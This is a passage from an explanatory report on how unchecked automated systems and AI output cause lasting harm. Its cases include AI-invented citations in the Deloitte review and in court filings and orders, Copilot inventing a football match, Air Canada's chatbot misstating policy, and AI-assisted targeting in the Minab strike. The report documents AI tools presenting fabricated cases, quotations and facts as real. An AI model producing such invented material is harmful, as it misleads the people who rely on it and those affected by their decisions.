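Firms also have less reason to prevent mistakes when others bear the losses. Knight bore most of its own trading loss and later paid a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, defended the decision not to cancel more trades by saying that there was no good reason to "socialize the losses". CrowdStrike's customers, by contrast, had their computers crash because of a release schedule they did not control.

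### When delay does more harm

Some irreversible actions are worth taking because waiting would be worse. If a car's automatic emergency brake activates unnecessarily, the jolt to the passengers cannot be undone. But waiting for the driver's approval would make the brake too late to prevent a collision.

Deciding whether to stage a release is harder for security updates, because staging leaves some customers without protection for longer. CrowdStrike argues that frequent updates are necessary to keep up with new threats. Suppose that delaying each update by an hour costs customers $100,000 in successful attacks. Suppose also that one update in 1,000 is faulty and would cause $500 million of damage, and that the delay would prevent 90% of it. The delay then prevents an average of $450,000 of damage per update, which is more than it costs. If only one update in 10,000 is faulty, the average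 falls to $45,000, and releasing the update immediately is better.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a single rule for all updates is likely to be wrong. An update that blocks an attack in progress may justify the risk of immediate release. CrowdStrike's faulty update was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, so delaying it by an hour would probably have done much less harm.

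Other people may also depend on an action being final. Someone who bought shares from Knight could have resold them minutes later, and cancelling the first trade would have disrupted the second. In a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012), Schapiro said that clear rules about which trades could be cancelled had given the market certainty.

Some actions are meant to be irreversible. A person who asks a company to delete their medical history does not want it to keep a copy that would let it reverse the deletion. Ding and colleagues note that a permanent, unalterable record makes auditing easier but makes requests for deletion impossible to fulfil.

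Operators can limit total losses even when individual actions cannot be undone. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. Its unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit could have stopped the program almost immediately. The account also held positions from other sources, so a limit that low might have interrupted legitimate trading. But even a $100 million limit would have taken effect in under a minute, without slowing earlier orders.

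## What happens when people rely on text an AI has invented?

People who rely on text an AI has invented often learn of the mistake from an outsider, after others have acted on the text. They can correct the document, but copies of the false version remain, and it may be too late to reverse a decision based on it.

An invented reference has an author, a title and a year, so it looks real until someone tries to find it. Because that search may take only a minute, an invented reference in a finished document is good evidence that nobody looked it up.

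### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In 2025 the Australian government published a review of the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The consultancy Deloitte wrote it under a contract worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review credited a colleague with a book she had not written. He found other invented references, and the review also contained a made-up quotation attributed to a Federal Court judgment.

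Rudge found these errors because he happened to know his colleague's work, but Deloitte's reviewers or the department's officials could have found them by checking a library catalogue and the text of the judgment.

That October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The new version left out the false quotation and had 127 references instead of 141. Deloitte refunded the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed, but Rudge observed that Deloitte had replaced single invented references with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not been based on any particular source.

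### A football match that never took place

In October 2025 a safety group in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a November match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had given the group an intelligence assessment that mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham. That match never took place, as anyone could have confirmed from published results.

Chief Constable Craig Guildford told the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee that the error came from a Google search. In January 2026 he wrote to the committee to correct this, saying the match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The force had failed to check the claim and had lost track of its source.

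By then Aston Villa had played the match without the visiting supporters, and correcting the error could not change that. But the invented match may not have decided the ban. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, found several other inaccuracies in the force's evidence. He concluded that the force had looked for material to support a ban it already favoured, and people who do that have little reason to question a result that supports their view.

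### Who answers for a chatbot

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow this, and the airline refused his claim.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, to a customer who had relied on a wrong answer from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that a firm is responsible for everything on its website and that customers need not check one page against another. This puts the duty to check on the firm, which can correct the answer for every customer at once. The ruling doesn't bind other courts. The tribunal also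 had no evidence about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used generative AI.

Courts have disagreed about whether AI companies are responsible for false statements their chatbots make about third parties. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused a radio host of embezzlement. The court gave weight to ChatGPT's warnings about errors, and the journalist had checked the claim and not published it. The same year, Hamburg's regional court issued an interim injunction against xAI over its chatbot Grok's false statement about a campaign group's funding.

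### Invented cases in court filings

Courts keep some of the best records of invented text, because judges often explain in writing what went wrong. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first prominent case, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such rulings, reports that the lawyers stood by the cases when challenged and submitted what they said were copies. ChatGPT had written those too, so the lawyers had gone back to ChatGPT instead of checking independent evidence. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge named on a fake opinion.

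Charlotin's database of AI hallucinations in legal filings grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025). By late November 2026 it had 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). A separate British list, barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October.

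The total exaggerates recent growth. The database gained 1,644 cases between mid-December 2025 and late November 2026, but Robert's quarterly figures for 2026 add up to only 1,390. Most of the other 254 are probably older decisions that Charlotin found later. But the database misses fakes that nobody noticed, because it generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material.

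Opposing lawyers have a reason to look for these errors, since exposing a fake case may help them win. But an opponent without a lawyer may not know how to look up a case, which may leave only the judge to check. Deloitte's report had no opposing side with a reason to look for errors.

### When a judge signs an order containing invented law

A case invented by AI does more damage in a judge's order than in a lawyer's brief, because people must obey the order. American judges commonly ask a lawyer for one side to draft the order, and an invented case can get in that way. By signing the order, the judge approves a text that may come from someone with an interest in the outcome.

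*Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025) describes a Georgia divorce in which a trial judge's order relied on two cases that did not exist. The wife had asked the court to reopen the case, saying her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before announcing the proceedings in a public notice. The order denied her request. The husband's lawyer had cited both nonexistent cases and appeared to have drafted the order.

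The wife pointed out the fake cases on appeal. The lawyer responded with a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were fictitious or irrelevant, including a fictitious one cited to support a request for legal fees. The Court of Appeals cancelled the order, required a new hearing and imposed a $2,500 penalty, the highest its rules allowed. The court suspected AI but made no finding about who or what had put the fake cases in the order.

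In a murder case, Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence, asked for a new trial. A prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI to draft the briefs opposing her request and the order refusing it, and did not verify the citations. The trial court issued the order in September 2025 with at least nine citations to cases that did not exist or did not support the point they were cited for.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that at a hearing in March 2026, the chief justice of Georgia's Supreme Court told Leslie that at least five of the cases didn't exist. Leslie first said she didn't believe the citations had been in her draft, but nine days later she admitted how she had prepared it. In May, nearly eight months after the order, the court vacated the order and suspended Leslie from appearing before the court for six months. Land (2026), in *Payne v. State*, writes that the justices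 had spent significant time on the misconduct instead of the merits of Payne's appeal. The justices told the trial court to issue a new order and not to let either side's lawyers write it.

Leslie had argued that the bad citations did not make the ruling wrong, according to Law360's *Ga. Prosecutor Suspended Over AI Errors In Murder Case*. She may be right, because a court can reach the right result for bad reasons. But Payne had to wait for the decision based on real law that she was entitled to.

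In June 2026 Georgia's Court of Appeals found at least one hallucinated case in another order drafted by a lawyer. It called the trial court's failure to notice any of the order's errors "regrettable" (Berman, 2026, *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*). The trial judge may have signed the order before the Supreme Court ruled in Payne's case, so this doesn't show that judges ignored the warning in that ruling.

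### An invented case that became part of the record

A California dispute over a dog named Kyra shows how an invented case can gain authority as it passes from one document to the next, like the false penicillin allergy. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) traces the path of one such case, *Marriage of Twigg*:

1. An article on Reddit described *Twigg* as a "watershed" ruling on custody.
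2. A friend sent the article to the dog owner's ex-wife, whose lawyer was also her cousin. The lawyer cited *Twigg* in a letter, and the ex-wife cited a fictional case in a statement to the court.
3. The ex-husband's lawyer, asked to write up the court's decision against him, included *Twigg* in the draft order, and the court commissioner signed it.
4. On appeal, the ex-wife's lawyer cited *Twigg* again. She later said she had assumed that citations in the court's official record "had already been vetted".

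It is uncertain whether an AI originally invented *Twigg*. When the ex-husband's lawyer finally challenged the case, the other lawyer supplied a false decision date and more false references for it, and conceded that these might have come from AI tools.

The appeal court fined her $5,000 but left the order in force. It held that the ex-husband had lost the right to object because his own lawyer had drafted the order and had not questioned the citations. An order that relies on invented law can therefore remain in force if the losing side doesn't check the citations in time. The Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* reports that the panel also warned that judges must verify the authorities cited in an order before they sign it.

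### Errors from a judge's own staff

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges issued faulty orders that their staff had prepared with AI. Judge Julien Neals (2025), in New Jersey, and Judge Henry Wingate (2025), in Mississippi, later explained the errors in letters to the federal courts' administrative office.

Judge Neals was deciding whether a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix could continue. An intern used ChatGPT for legal research, against the judge's policy, and the court published an early draft of the opinion on 30 June. CorMedix's lawyers wrote to the court 22 days later to point out errors, including false quotations and misstated outcomes of real cases. Grassley (2025), a letter to Neals from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, lists their complaints. Neals withdrew the opinion and wrote that doing so quickly had avoided "any irreparable harm".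 His corrected opinion in August also let the lawsuit continue, as Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports, so the errors did not change the result.

Wingate's case concerned a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. A law clerk used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order, which the court published on 20 July. The state's lawyers asked for corrections, and the judge replaced the order three days later. The two judges' orders misquoted state law, named people who were not in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

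After the replacement, Wingate issued a longer-lasting injunction against the Mississippi law. In October 2026 a federal appeals court vacated the injunction and gave the case to another judge, as Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*.

Both judges normally put drafts through several levels of review, including a citation check, but in each case someone published a draft that hadn't been through these reviews. A review protects an organisation only if staff can't publish without it. Neals has since written down his ban on using AI for research and drafting, and has strengthened his review process. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review each draft independently, and staff to attach a printed copy of every case it cites. Printing would expose a case that doesn't exist, but someone must still read the printout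 to find a false quotation.

### Why retraction is incomplete

Withdrawing a document doesn't remove the copies. Wingate took his faulty order out of public view so that nobody would cite it, but a copy remains attached to a motion in the same case and the clerk's office keeps another. Hiding a faulty order also keeps the public from seeing what went wrong. A clearly labelled copy would warn readers without hiding the mistake.

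Text an AI has invented can spread even when it is published with a warning. Castel attached one of the fake opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling in *Mata* with a do-not-cite watermark. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main legal research services, Westlaw and Lexis, at first copied the opinion's full text into their databases and added links to the citations inside it. Within days they had replaced the text with an image that users could view but not search, and that had no links.

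This quarantine seems to have worked. By June 2026 only one other court had cited *Varghese*, and it did so to describe the danger of fake cases. But *Varghese* is the most famous fake case in American law, and a little-known fake may not get the same attention. Both services now put warnings on rulings that discuss suspected hallucinations, though they have sometimes linked a fake citation to a real case with the same reference number.

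A correction can also leave the falsehood in place or add to it. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa (2026) describes a Delaware dispute over legal fees in which opponents told a lawyer that his AI-revised brief contained invented quotations. The next day his side filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Masnick reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, replaced a brief containing fake cases with one that had more of them.

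### Have sanctions and disclosure rules helped?

After *Mata*, the programmer Simon Willison hoped that publicity would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) looked back on that hope as naive. Far more people were using AI by then, so sanctions may have slowed the problem even though they clearly did not stop it.

The quarterly number of cases in Charlotin's database has fallen recently. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a drop of 19%. Some of this drop may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions from the later months. The fourth-quarter count, 117 so far, is even less complete.

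If the fall is real, it is more impressive than it looks, because AI use has kept growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection cases, filed in two California counties in 2026.

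Charlotin mainly credits better AI models, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. His explanation is plausible, but the errors may also have become harder to spot. A federal appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Searching for the case name would not catch these errors.

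The usual fines may be too small to change a busy lawyer's behaviour. If checking a brief takes an hour, worth $300, and one unchecked brief in 100 leads to a $5,000 fine, skipping the check saves $300 and costs $50 on average. The fine would have to exceed $30,000 to make checking cheaper, unless the lawyer also feared losing clients or a licence. Some courts have reached that level. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case over one lawyer's false citations and ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them. Other courts only issue a reminder. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority told a lawyer to take more care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions.

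Professional discipline does not apply to people who represent themselves, and lawyers who know the risks still make mistakes. Brinsa writes that the Delaware lawyer chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had written rules on using AI and had put over 200 of its staff through training. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally.

Under disclosure rules, a judge learns that someone used AI, but not whether the cited cases exist. Verification rules are more useful because they require someone to check. In 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lawyers embrace AI tools amid lack of uniform rules in courts*, Judge Brantley Starr of Texas ordered that filings be either free of AI or checked by a person against printed reports or traditional databases. Florida's Supreme Court went further in May 2026, according to UNC Law Library, and required every filing to include a statement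 that its authorities exist and are cited accurately. A lawyer can still sign such a statement without checking.

No study has yet separated the effect of these rules from that of better models. Courts could measure the rules' effect by running every filing through an automated citation checker and comparing similar courts with and without a rule. The checker could also flag cases it can't find before a judge reads the brief, whether or not a lawyer filed it. Someone would still have to read the real cases to see whether they support the argument.

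## What happens when officials act on automated decisions about people?

When officials act on an automated decision without checking it, the person affected often has to prove the decision wrong after losing money or freedom. A government can repay money it should not have taken, but people in Australia and Michigan waited years for full compensation. An arrest or a missile strike harms people immediately.

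### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used rule-based automation, not modern AI, to look for overpaid welfare benefits. A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year. The scheme spread that total evenly across its fortnights. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* explains that the debts came from the difference between this average and the income people had reported.

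Suppose a student earns nothing for the first half of the year and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. She then stops claiming and takes a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight, so she earns A$26,000 over the year, or A$1,000 a fortnight on average. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$300 a fortnight.

| During the 13 fortnights on benefit | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
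|---|---:|---:|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$150 |
| Total benefit due | A$6,500 | A$1,950 |
| Apparent debt | A$0 | A$4,550 |

The student reported her income correctly and owes nothing. The tax record is also correct, so checking it again would not reveal the mistake. The A$4,550 debt comes entirely from the assumption that she earned the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme for the official inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students are especially unlikely to earn a steady income over a tax year, because it does not coincide with the academic year.

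Before Robodebt, officials typically investigated a mismatch themselves, for example by asking an employer for pay records. Under the scheme, the person who received the letter had to explain the mismatch. The government looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so someone contacted in 2016 might have needed payslips from a job they had left five years earlier. If they could not supply them, the department could use their average income instead.

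The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in July 2023 that the way the scheme averaged incomes was inaccurate and unlawful. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Members of a tribunal that hears welfare appeals had ruled against averaging many times during the scheme, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But those rulings decided only individual cases, and the department went on averaging other people's incomes.

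The Australian government's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. In November 2020 the government settled a class action by agreeing to repay A$751 million it had collected and add A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025) reports that about half of the victims would have received less than A$100 from the interest. The government distributed that money in 2022, so a person who paid a false debt in 2016 waited about six years for it.

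After the Royal Commission's findings, the claimants' lawyers challenged the first settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, plus up to A$73.5 million for administration and legal costs. Reuters' *Australia agrees to record $309m payout to victims* (2025) puts the total cost of repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion. The repayments and the two settlements add up to only about A$1.4 billion, so the higher figure probably includes debts the government cancelled before people had paid them.

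Repayment could not undo everything that followed from the debts. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In late 2013, Michigan introduced MiDAS, a $47 million rule-based computer system that decided whether people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. A state report described it as designed to work "without human intervention", according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). By mid-2015, MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud.

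The best-known error rates for Michigan's automated unemployment fraud system come from subsets of its cases. The state auditor found in February 2016 that only 8% of appeals had confirmed the fraud finding. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports this as a 92% error rate, which could overstate the rate for all cases because innocent people may have been more likely to appeal. A later state review covered only some of the cases but did not depend on appeals, and it found that 93% of the findings it examined were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

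The state then began reviewing about 28,000 more cases. By May 2017 it had reversed 47.5% of those it had examined that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If the same share of the whole batch was wrong, and the earlier review reversed about 20,000 findings, then about two thirds of MiDAS's accusations across both reviews were wrong, which is lower than the rate usually reported.

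One cause of MiDAS's errors was missing data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed, because of an apparent fault in importing data that records obtained by the Detroit Free Press point to. Claimants who sued in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* also alleged that the system spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt spread them over a year.

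The state could demand the benefits back, add interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount of the benefits, and take the money from wages and tax refunds. A person accused of wrongly receiving $3,000 could therefore owe $15,000 before interest.

According to the claimants in *Cahoo*, MiDAS sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and found fraud if the person did not reply within ten days. The auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified people of the accusations, so they could not appeal in time.

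Bridge Michigan reports that MiDAS flagged 40,000 people with valid claims and that the state forced many of them to pay. Michigan agreed to reforms in 2017 and refunded many of the people it had wrongly charged. It agreed to a separate $20 million settlement only in 2022, at least seven years after the accusations.

### Missing return flights and British child benefit

In 2025 Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), suspended child benefit for 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested they might have left the country. At least 59% turned out to be eligible or had their payments restored after an employment check. HMRC identified the claimants by matching records from different databases, not by using modern AI.

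The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains why the travel records HMRC used wrongly showed some people as abroad. The records came mainly from passenger details that airlines send to the Home Office before departure, so they included people who had booked a trip but never gone. They covered only flights, so a parent who flew to France and came home by ferry still appeared to be abroad, as did someone who flew out of Northern Ireland and returned through Dublin and across the land border.

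HMRC knew that the data could not establish where anyone lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that the claimant was still working in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC dropped the check when it expanded the scheme in August 2025. The government told Parliament in a written answer that this was to "streamline the process" (UK Parliament, 2025). HMRC told the auditors that the main reason was staffing. The experienced staff were not available, and it considered the check too complicated for their temporary replacements.

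HMRC stopped each claimant's payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, then gave them a month to prove they lived in Britain. It asked for return tickets, a letter from a school, bank statements and a summary of medical records. For trips to most European countries, HMRC sent a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. If claimants did not reply, HMRC ended their benefit.

People who had not travelled could not produce a return ticket. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry* describes Sharna Vincent, whose family had booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 and cancelled it because of a serious illness. A letter questioning their residence arrived two years later.

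When HMRC applied a simpler version of the employment check in autumn 2025, it automatically restored 5,327 payments. But about 14,000 of the suspended claimants were eligible or passed that check, so running it at the start would still have left about 8,700 of them without their money. Suspending payments before asking questions therefore did more damage than omitting the check. HMRC had also suspended payments first in the pilot, which it considered a success because 61% of the claimants it investigated were ineligible. Up to 1,400 of the others had lost payments they were entitled to.

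These error counts are uncertain in both directions. HMRC began allowing people to confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, which may have let some ineligible claimants through. It also counted people who did not reply as ineligible, but some of them may have been living in Britain and unable to cope with the questions.

Reversal was much faster than in Australia or Michigan. HMRC completed 76% of the enquiries into eligible claimants by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, but it could not tell the auditors how long the average claimant went without payments. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each.

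HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with the employment check, ferry and rail records, and a month's notice before any suspension. The notice is cheap compared with the £60 million that HMRC estimates the first rollout saved. At the 2026–27 rates, paying the roughly 9,000 ineligible claimants for another month would have cost £1 million to £2 million if most had one or two children.

### The right to have a person decide

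Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by automated means. The right covers decisions with legal effects, such as ending a benefit, or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan.

The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents or a law allows it. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the outcome and ask for a human to intervene. If it relies on a law, that law must include suitable safeguards.

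The word "solely" leaves an obvious way around the rule. A credit agency can produce a score automatically and say it decides nothing, while the bank that refuses the loan says an employee made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice considered this arrangement in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A person who had been refused a loan wanted SCHUFA to disclose more about the score and delete some of the data.

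The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this rule, the applicant could be unable to get an explanation from either company, because the bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say that the bank was responsible. The judgment places duties on the company that produces an output as well as the one that uses it.

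It is still unclear how much reliance counts as "strongly". A bank that refuses almost everyone with a low score probably meets the test, while one that treats the score as a minor factor may not.

The same court strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A company must explain, in a form the person can understand, how it actually used their data to reach the result, and a complicated formula is not enough. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 to make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

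Britain relaxed its own rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may make most decisions automatically if they tell the people affected and let them contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so a decision may still count as solely automated even if an employee clicked to approve it.

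HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making for child benefit, because staff suspended each payment manually. But staff could have done this without checking anything first. An employee who sees only a flight out and no flight back has no evidence that the claimant is at home, and HMRC had removed the payroll check that would have supplied some.

Human review under Article 22 usually comes after the decision, whereas Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight while the system is in use. Article 22 does not require an organisation to wait until the review is over before acting on the decision. For a family that relies on child benefit, a month's notice before payments stop may be more useful than a right to a review that starts afterwards.

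### An arrest after a facial recognition match

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters for stealing five watches from a shop in October 2018. He had not committed the theft. Michigan State Police had run a still from the shop's security video through facial recognition software, which matched it to an old driving licence photo of Williams.

The report that accompanied the match warned that the match was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest. Detroit police then put Williams's photo in a lineup of six photos and showed it to a security contractor. She had watched the video but had not seen the theft in person, and she picked Williams.

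Her choice added little independent evidence for the match. Facial recognition software searches for people who resemble the person in an image, so a witness comparing the photos with the same video is likely to choose the person the software found. As with the dental patient's false allergy, two records seemed to confirm each other because both came from one source.

A large database makes false matches more likely. Suppose police search 40 million licence photos for a thief seen in a blurred video, and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in a million. It will return about 40 innocent people, whether or not the thief is in the database. Some may look more like the blurred figure than the thief's own photo does.

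Police held Williams for about 30 hours. When officers showed him the still, he held it beside his face to show that it was not him. Prosecutors later dropped the case, but that could not undo the detention or what his daughters had seen.

Detroit settled with Williams for $300,000 in June 2024 and changed its rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone based on a facial recognition match alone, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one. They first need other evidence linking the person to the crime, which could be as simple as a phone record that places the suspect near the shop. Looking for this evidence would often clear an innocent person before an arrest.

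### The gun alert that a reviewer had cancelled

On 20 October 2025, an AI system that scans security video for guns raised an alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The supposed gun was an empty crisp packet in a student's hand. The school district's safety staff reviewed the images, saw no weapon and cancelled the alert.

The principal, who did not realise that the safety staff had cancelled the alert, told the school's police officer about it, and the officer called the local precinct. Police ordered the student to the ground at gunpoint, handcuffed him and searched him before they found the packet.

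Omnilert, which makes the system, acknowledged the false alarm but said the process had worked as intended because the system had quickly sent the image to people who could verify it. That fairly describes the software's part and the first review, but the process as a whole failed because cancelling the alert did not stop people from acting on it.

A school could make the software wait for a reviewer's confirmation before it notifies anyone who can call the police. This would delay the response when the gun is real, and a few seconds could matter in a shooting. The school could instead have the software alert everyone immediately and show each of them whether a reviewer has confirmed or cancelled the alert. That would avoid the delay, but a cancellation would have to reach officers already on their way, not only the principal.

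### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in wars, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 182, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT.

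Airwars writes that, as of June, the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm, though it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. The Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation in late November, so most of what is publicly known about the cause comes from unnamed officials and other sources who spoke to journalists.

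The accounts agree most clearly that the record of the site was outdated. The school stood on land that had once been part of the military compound, and US databases still listed it that way. Satellite images showed walls, separate entrances and a playground. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that some analysts had noticed the changes but nobody updated the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

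The military also had warnings that its information was old. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence. The alerts appeared in the Pentagon's own target-preparation software. If this account is right, the software did warn its users, unlike the database field that turned a guess about an allergy into a fact, and people chose to go ahead anyway.

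### What AI contributed to the strike

The US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps staff choose and plan strikes. O'Connor reports that, with its help, US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages about one every 86 seconds, but it does not show how long anyone spent on a particular target, because many people worked at once and had prepared some targets long before.

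Officials involved in the Pentagon review told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI was one of several preventable failures (Torpey, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person could have accepted the recommendation without checking it.

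Six months before Bloomberg's report, Albergotti (2026) gave a different account in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign said the compound had probably been on a target list people had compiled over decades. On this account, analysts missed public information about the school and changes in the satellite images, and AI might have caught the error by comparing old and new images or searching the internet.

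The two accounts conflict less than their headlines do. People could have put the compound on the list years earlier, and Maven could then have recommended it because the database still listed it as a military site. In that case the original error was human, and the software helped people act on it faster. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from false assumptions nobody had challenged, and that AI that only copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

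Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). This claim would be consistent with Maven processing a false record as designed, but Palantir has an obvious interest in blaming the record. By November the company was emphasising civilian protection, which TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes as a response to a divided Washington.

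Maven reportedly also used Claude, Anthropic's language model. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike. A company that cannot find out how a customer used its model cannot check whether the model contributed to a mistake.

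AI's share of the blame can't yet be settled because several facts aren't public. It isn't known whether Maven selected the site itself or only displayed an existing entry, whether Claude processed any information about it, what the people who approved the strike saw, how long they had, or whether they would have rejected the target with more time. If they would have relied on the same database, a slower process might have led to the same strike, and "over-reliance on AI" would be a poor explanation. But if a reviewer would have used another hour to look at a recent satellite image, the speed that AI made possible was an important cause.

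The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that the military has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The new tools could help if they compare each target with recent images and public maps. A tool that consulted only the old database would have confirmed that the school was a military base.

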